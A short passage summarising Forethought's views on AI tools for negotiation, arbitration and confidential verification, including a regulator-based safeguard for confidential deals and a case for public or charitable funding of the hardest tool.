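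Forethought uses "defence-favoured" to describe versions of these tools that their builders have chosen carefully to limit such abuse. It considers transparent facilitation fairly safe. One safeguard for confidential deals would be to have the auditor check only agreements that a regulator had read. Two laboratories could then still hide their data from each other, but they couldn't hide the terms of their agreement from the regulator.

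Forethought argues that someone will build these tools anyway, so people who care about the risks should start early and influence their design. It expects some versions to do more good than harm, but isn't yet confident which. Companies already have good commercial reasons to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration. They have less reason to pay for confidential verification, which would largely benefit others and which Forethought ranks as the hardest of the six to build. Forethought therefore thinks governments and charities should help fund it.
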